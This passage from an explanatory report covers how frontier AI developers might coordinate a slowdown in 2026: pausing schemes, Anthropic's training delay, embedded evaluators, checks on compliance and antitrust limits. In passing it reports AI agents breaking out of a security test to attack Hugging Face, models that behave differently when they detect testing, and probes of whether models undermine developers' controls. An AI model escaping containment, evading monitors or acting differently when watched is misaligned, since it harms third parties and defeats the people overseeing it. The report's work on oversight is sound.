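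Rivals also have to believe that Anthropic will keep these promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned earlier commitments when competition made them inconvenient. Anthropic's board can change the policy again as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, and the company revised it four more times between February and July. A conditional promise may be easier to keep under pressure because it requires less of the company. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want a commitment that Anthropic could not rewrite alone.

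### Coordinated pausing

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their conditions separately, with different thresholds. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one failed test would stop work at several companies. It has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers or outside specialists test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
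2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on sale and publishes no related research.
3. **Notify.** The developer or a third party alerts other developers, who pause their own work on similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
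5. **Resume.** Work restarts once the model meets a safety threshold, which may involve harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

A developer loses less by discovering a danger under this scheme. If it has to pause alone whenever it finds a dangerous ability, it falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason not to look too hard for one. If its rivals must pause too, it can report the result and keep its lead.

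The rivals, however, have to stop because of a model they did not build, and they will be tempted to argue that their own models are not similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest that similarity could depend on design, size, training data or computing power, but they do not settle on a definition or specify how dangerous a model must be to fail. They want pauses to be rare because they are so disruptive, but a threshold set too high would miss the models the scheme is meant to catch. Participants would also have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models, since nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded.

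The scheme could take four forms, from public pressure to legal duty:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
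| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before a release, and outsiders press them to pause if the results look bad. This could start immediately, but Alaga and Schuett regard it as a stopgap because money and prestige may influence developers more than public pressure does.

A pausing agreement is a contract with financial penalties. A developer could still be tempted to pay the penalty and carry on if a few months' lead were worth more than the fine. The Frontier Model Forum could instead require developers to commit to pausing as a condition of membership.

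Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and each developer would authorize it to alert the others. But one organization's judgement could then cost a company billions of dollars. Developers might prefer to choose their own auditors, but then a company that had fallen behind might want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

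In the last version, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator can fine a company that ignores them. This version needs legislation but not developers' consent.

Experts supported the basic idea when Alaga and Schuett were writing. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easier to accept in principle than when a particular model is at stake.

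The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that failed tests are too narrow a trigger. The agents broke out of a security test, and their actions were as much a danger as their abilities. Alaga and Schuett allow for tests of a model's alignment as well as its abilities, but an agreement would also have to specify which real incidents should stop work.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. It wanted companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). It also warned that a company that slowed down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). It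 had used the same argument in February to justify dropping its unconditional promise.

In a joint statement published on July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several developers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The statement opened with 1,134 signatures, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and a later copy lists 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

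The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance problem, where two companies may both want a slower pace without either realizing that the other does. After July, each company knew that senior people at its rivals had expressed the same concern. But the signatures are modest evidence of how those companies would behave, because the signatories asked the government to do the work and gave up little by signing.

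On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers, and urged every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

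Under Amodei's proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

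The essay sets out three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. This was a sensible place to start, because rivals cannot respond to a slowdown they cannot check.

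*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed shortly afterward that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The four leaders had endorsed a goal but had not made an agreement, because they still had to settle details such as how much to slow down, for how long and what would trigger the slowdown.

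Late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would show the proposal was an election-season ploy or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules to their own advantage. Sacks was right that the companies had so far offered mostly words. But a refusal would not have proved bad faith, because a sincere company in an assurance problem would also hesitate to slow down alone.

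In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) offers a better test by looking at what Amodei was willing to give up. Karpf points out that Amodei was worried, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public.

### What the companies did

In an interview released on the day of the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He also promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, and said that it did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Staying private may spare OpenAI some pressure from investors to release models quickly, but it does not by itself slow development. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but because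 of problems with that model, not under any plan to pace the industry.

On November 18, the Future of Life Institute published a statement by critics who condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race" to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale the next day and raised a record $81 billion.

On November 30, eleven weeks after Sacks's challenge, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to any incident. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

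Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company has also paused some model launches.

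Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

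The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would buy. In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers a slight underestimate. The group also modeled waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require:

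| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume the wait continues throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

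Waiting two weeks before using each new model to help develop its successor can slow progress more than delaying pretraining by six weeks. Anthropic's researchers, and the models that help them, keep working while pretraining is on hold, so the next model can start in January with better methods. The two-week wait postpones the speedup that every new model would bring to this work.

The gains are small compared with what the critics want. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström calls it optimistic to assume that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. Under that assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days.

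### Why a delay by one company buys little

Suppose the leading developer will reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and its closest rival in 14. If only the leader delays by six months, the capability arrives just two months later, because the rival gets there first. A delay by the leader alone postpones the capability by the length of the delay or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. If both companies delay by six months, the capability arrives six months later.

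Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may fit within that gap, but a few more would use it up. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead has the same limit, since it lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If American companies slow down together, they gain at most as much time as their lead over Chinese companies, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months.

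A company that delays alone may also make its own model safer. If rivals can confirm the delay, it gives them better evidence of the company's intentions than an essay does.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, offers a different defense of Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% when it develops powerful AI quickly and 60% when a rival does, it would expect stopping alone to lower that chance. But OpenAI's leaders may believe the reverse, in which case both companies would keep going and at least one would be wrong. The effect is like that of enmity in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because each developer cuts corners partly to keep the other from winning. If they slowed down together, they would not have to settle which was more trustworthy.

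### What a joint delay would need

A joint delay needs a trigger that every participant can recognize, and such a trigger is hard to define. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's policy also describes a doubling, but in the pace of progress in AI's capabilities as a whole, compared with progress made without much help from AI. A rival relying on Anthropic's promises therefore could not tell from METR's finding whether those promises had come into force.

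Lifland would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than stop models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than settle disputes over whether a model is safe. But the limit would also slow harmless research, and it might have to be tightened over time because companies would find ways to learn more from each experiment.

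The agreement would also have to specify which activities companies must stop. If they paused only pretraining, they could all comply and still lose very little time, as the estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests.

Participants also need to know when they may start again. Anthropic can judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress, but in a joint delay the companies would disagree. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers whose models passed the tests will want to resume before the one whose model failed. A fixed end date avoids that dispute, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. If work resumes only when a model passes a safety test, the pause could drag on, and a company that was behind might welcome that. One compromise would be a minimum period followed by a test, with a final date after which the pause ends unless the participants renew it.

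If one company cheats, the others must be free to speed up again, or they will be racing carefully against a careless rival. But a single mistaken accusation should not end the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a company that cheats in a 12-month race gains only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than six months. The other companies could therefore investigate for two months before responding, as long as they spotted signs of cheating within the first four months.

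Someone has to run that investigation and decide whether the conditions for starting or ending a pause have been met. The participating companies are poor judges, since a pause helps those that are behind and hurts the leader. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only one organization, ARC Evals (now METR), could act as a shared auditor. Anthropic has since let METR review internal data and interview staff.

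METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot order a company to stop training. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. An AI auditor would need a contract or a law to enforce its decisions, and a contract would have to set a penalty for breaking the pause that outweighed the benefit of a head start.

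## Checking whether rivals comply

A penalty for breaking a pause does not deter a company that is certain it won't be caught. Hidden breaches also undermine trust between companies that would rather be careful. In the assurance problem, suppose a firm is 60% sure that its rival will be careful, but needs to be two-thirds sure before it will be careful itself. A year without reported breaches should not make the firm any surer if nobody could have detected one.

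If inspectors catch half of all careless companies and never accuse a careful one, a rival that passes inspection has a 75% chance of being careful (60 in 80), which is above the two-thirds the firm needs. Catching slightly more than one careless company in four would be enough. Fairly unreliable checks can therefore help firms in an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma the checks must also be backed by a penalty.

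To check the promises that AI companies have made or discussed, an inspector would need to know when training runs start, how much computing power they use, and what staff and AI agents do with unreleased models. The inspector would also need test results, including failures, and evidence about security, incidents and the pace of automated research. Rivals can learn some of the test results from a released model, but late, and they can learn very little about the rest.

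Outsiders could get this information in six ways:

| Channel | Who looks | At what | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Anyone | What the company chooses to publish | Everyone |
| Outside audits | An auditor the company hires | Whether agreed controls exist and work | The board, and sometimes the public |
| Incident reports | Officials | Failures the company has noticed | The government |
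| Whistleblowers | Employees | Whatever their jobs show them | Officials, directors or the press |
| Monitoring of computing power | Cloud companies, chip sellers or inspectors | Chips, electricity and running time | Whoever runs the scheme |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Internal systems, documents and staff | The company in full, the public in part |

### Reports, audits and incidents

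A company can publish every report that a code requires and still leave its rivals with the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In an unpublished version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 but called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

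METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report cited a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and coarse questions. Rivals who read only the public reports could not have made most of these criticisms.

Auditors can see private documents, but a company can satisfy them by agreeing to a narrow audit at a convenient time. Outside testers have often examined only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

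A company can only report the incidents it notices. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so it could not have reported it then. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year, and one detects 18 of them while the other detects five. If both report everything they know, the company with worse monitoring will appear safer. A duty to report incidents therefore gives companies a reason not to look for them, unless someone also tests their monitoring.

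### Whistleblowers and computing power

Employees see things that no report contains, and some of them speak up. Two did at OpenAI before the attack, but they spoke to executives, and rivals heard about it only afterward, through the press. Whistleblower protection laws make it safer to go to outsiders, but staff can still have good reasons to keep quiet even when a company complies with those laws. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. The company dropped those terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never used them.

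Employees who own shares may lose money if they expose a problem that delays a release. People who work on one part of a model may not know that another team skipped a test. So silence from staff is weak evidence that a company is complying, but inspectors can use a specific complaint to decide where to look.

Large training runs are harder to hide than documents. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount above which California's law treats a model as a frontier model. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity. This would show how heavily the chips had been used but not for what purpose, because the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and learns from its scores,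 much of the computation goes into generating text, as it does when the model serves customers. A company could evade a limit on training by labeling some of it as another use.

Monitoring computing power would probably also have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

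### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place inside each frontier developer. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would also adopt it.

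Two short trials had already shown that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies could work. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both trials and recommends that evaluators instead work continuously, see whatever the company's own risk assessors can see, and publish detailed reports at least every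 three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing.

Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have this access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

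OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
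| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that were not on sale. Rivals will not see the unredacted findings, which will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

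Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about the company is unlikely to welcome that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

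OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the partners are credible and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but that the program does not fulfill Altman's promise.

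Other companies have committed to less. Charnock and colleagues note that Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have signaled general support for embedded evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also have to hire an external auditor by December 31 under the White House Accord, but an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy that requirement.

### What happened to examiners inside banks

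American regulators have stationed examiners inside large banks for decades, and some have grown too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, later said that superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months but denied that the dispute was the reason. Outsiders know about the dispute mainly because Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

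Examiners can also miss problems at a firm even when they work on site. Dozens of them worked inside JPMorgan in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important figures out of its regular reports and that examiners had failed to follow up. Examiners at other banks have found problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

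Bank regulators try to limit these problems by moving lead examiners to a different bank every few years. Since 2004, federal law has also required some senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

AI evaluators may need stricter rules, because they and the developers recruit from the same small group of researchers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the developer. METR is in a better position because it took no payment from Anthropic for its study of automated research, though it did accept free use of the company's models. Rotating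 evaluators would be harder to copy, because a new one would need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and few people are qualified.

### A limit on automated research

Suppose several developers each agree not to use AI to more than double the pace at which their models improve. Evaluators would need a measure of progress, such as an index that combines scores on many tests. They would then compare how fast a company's scores rose before and after it automated much of its research.

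METR did roughly this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

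With a limit of 2, this result would not show whether Anthropic was complying. If evaluators accused a company only when the whole interval was above the limit, and the interval kept the same proportions, they would have to measure a pace of about 2.5 before they could act. A company could therefore exceed the limit by about a quarter without anyone being able to prove it, which would give it about six extra months of progress, at the old pace, each year.

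The parties could also dispute the method of analysis. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. A company under suspicion would argue for a method that gives a figure near the bottom of this range, so the agreement would have to fix the method in advance. But a company that knew the method could make its progress look slower by withholding its best internal models from the tests.

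The evaluators would also have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that speeds up research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the overall pace is 1.9, that share means AI alone would produce a pace of about 1.7. If AI accounted for half the acceleration, the figure would be about 1.45.

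Even full access to the same evidence may not settle whether a developer has complied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A simpler rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, would be easier to check because evaluators could look in access logs for the model's first use instead of having to prove a change in the rate of progress. A company could still cheat by using a nearly finished version of the model before the 14 days officially began.

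### Proving compliance without helping rivals

The evidence that would reassure a rival can also help it catch up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted material, which at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

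The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but they may also protect the public, since a race can become more dangerous when developers know more about each other's capabilities. From METR's headline result alone, every developer could learn that automated research was probably working, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the result led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, which gives developers more reason to rush.

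Companies may be able to publish more than they usually do. In November OpenAI released data on how well its successive models predict text, which is evidence of how fast it is progressing. But a company that publishes such data voluntarily can stop when the figures become awkward.

Alternatively, a trusted third party could examine everything and tell the other companies only whether each one passed or failed. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply the same test to both. A pass would reveal little about how a company trains its models but could still reassure a rival.

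A fail would reveal more than a pass. If the rule limited the pace of automated research, rivals would learn that the company had exceeded the limit, and might try to do the same. A pass-or-fail verdict also hides uncertainty. If the limit were 2, METR's estimate of 1.9 would pass, although the true figure could easily be higher. The third party could also be allowed to return a verdict of "too close to call", which would lead to a closer inspection instead of an accusation.

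The third party would also be a target for thieves because it would hold several developers' secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the data on each developer's computers and taking away only their conclusions, but then nobody outside that developer can recheck their work.

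## Whether competition law allows such agreements

Outside evaluators could in principle confirm that several AI companies had slowed down together, but their agreement to do so might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law from 1890, bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban nearly every business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

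Courts use two main methods to decide which agreements are unreasonable. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without considering whether they had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of method often decides the outcome.

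The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. The FTC, state attorneys general and customers can bring civil suits. Customers who win receive three times their losses, and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why courts might treat a joint pause as illegal per se. On the face of it, competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are agreeing to limit output. A court might still use the rule of reason because it had little experience of such arrangements, or because the product could not exist without some cooperation. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court weighed the benefits and harms of a limit on televised college football games because sports leagues need common rules, but it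 still struck the limit down. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their products depend on cooperation, because they already sell them without it.

### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hurried designs that endangered the public.

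The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not decide whether low bids made buildings less safe, because it considered the answer irrelevant. Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry could not defend restraining it by arguing that it was harmful. AI companies that justified a pause by saying that racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

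Felstead suggests that courts might treat frontier AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in the engineer's contract. Companies would probably do better to argue that their agreement improves competition. For instance, a common safety test could help buyers tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which few can do now. That argument is harder to make for an agreement to release nothing.

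### How carmakers cooperated to delay safety

Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution-control devices. The companies had agreed to share research and patents on the devices, which sounds like the cooperation AI safety researchers want. But the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices, and that none would install them before the others.

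According to the government, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices made by other firms, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls.

If one carmaker had installed a device early, it would have shown regulators that the others could do the same. Amodei calls this kind of competition a race to the top, and the alleged agreement prevented it. AI companies that set safety standards together could likewise agree, even tacitly, not to exceed them. A legitimate agreement should therefore set a minimum level of care and leave each company free to do more.

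Private standards bodies have the same weakness. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to attend a meeting of a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes. The steel makers cited safety concerns, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could not escape antitrust liability by treating the vote as lobbying.

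### Which forms of cooperation carry most risk

Most joint work on AI safety would probably be lawful, according to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The risk rises as companies give up more of their freedom to develop and sell models:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Low | It limits nobody's output, provided companies leave out prices and release dates |
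| Designing and running common tests | Low | Federal law already favors joint research and testing |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Considerable | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| Formal agreement to pause | High | Competitors promise each other to limit output |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a modest form of joint testing, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful but could also reveal a rival's plans.

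The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some cooperation between developers. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it feared that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American research. Courts must judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it probably would not protect a pause.

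Alaga and Schuett propose a mutual auditor, with each developer signing its own contract with the same tester. This plan falls between joint testing and an agreement to pause. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would let the companies plausibly argue for the rule of reason. Separate contracts do not fully protect companies, though. Five book publishers each signed their own contract with Apple to sell e-books, and a federal court still found in 2013 that Apple had organized a conspiracy among them to raise prices.

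A company that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk under section 1. If a law requires every company to pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy either.

### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

Companies in a joint pause need firm commitments, inspections, a penalty for cheating and notification when a rival's model fails a test. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. If the companies exchange only vague assurances, they will be safer in court but have less reason to trust each other.

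Competition law is less of an obstacle if AI companies face an assurance problem, where each might slow down if it saw good evidence that the others had. Courts do not treat parallel decisions as an agreement merely because each company expected its rivals to act the same way. Evaluators could therefore encourage a slowdown by publishing what they found at each company, without any contract between the companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would also need penalties for cheating, and a private contract imposing them would be the kind most likely to be illegal.

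The prospect of a lawsuit also makes cooperation less attractive. In the original assurance problem, a firm had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful before cooperating made sense. If being careful under a joint agreement adds an expected legal cost of 0.25 for each firm, the required confidence rises to 80%. At a cost of 0.5, even a firm certain that its rival would be careful would gain nothing by cooperating.

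Public offers to slow down carry some legal risk. The FTC can act against a company that invites a competitor to collude, even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described on a public call with investors how a price war could end. An AI company that publicly says it will slow down if its rivals do is also making a conditional offer, although about safety rather than prices.

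### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops AI. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, is before the federal court for northern California.

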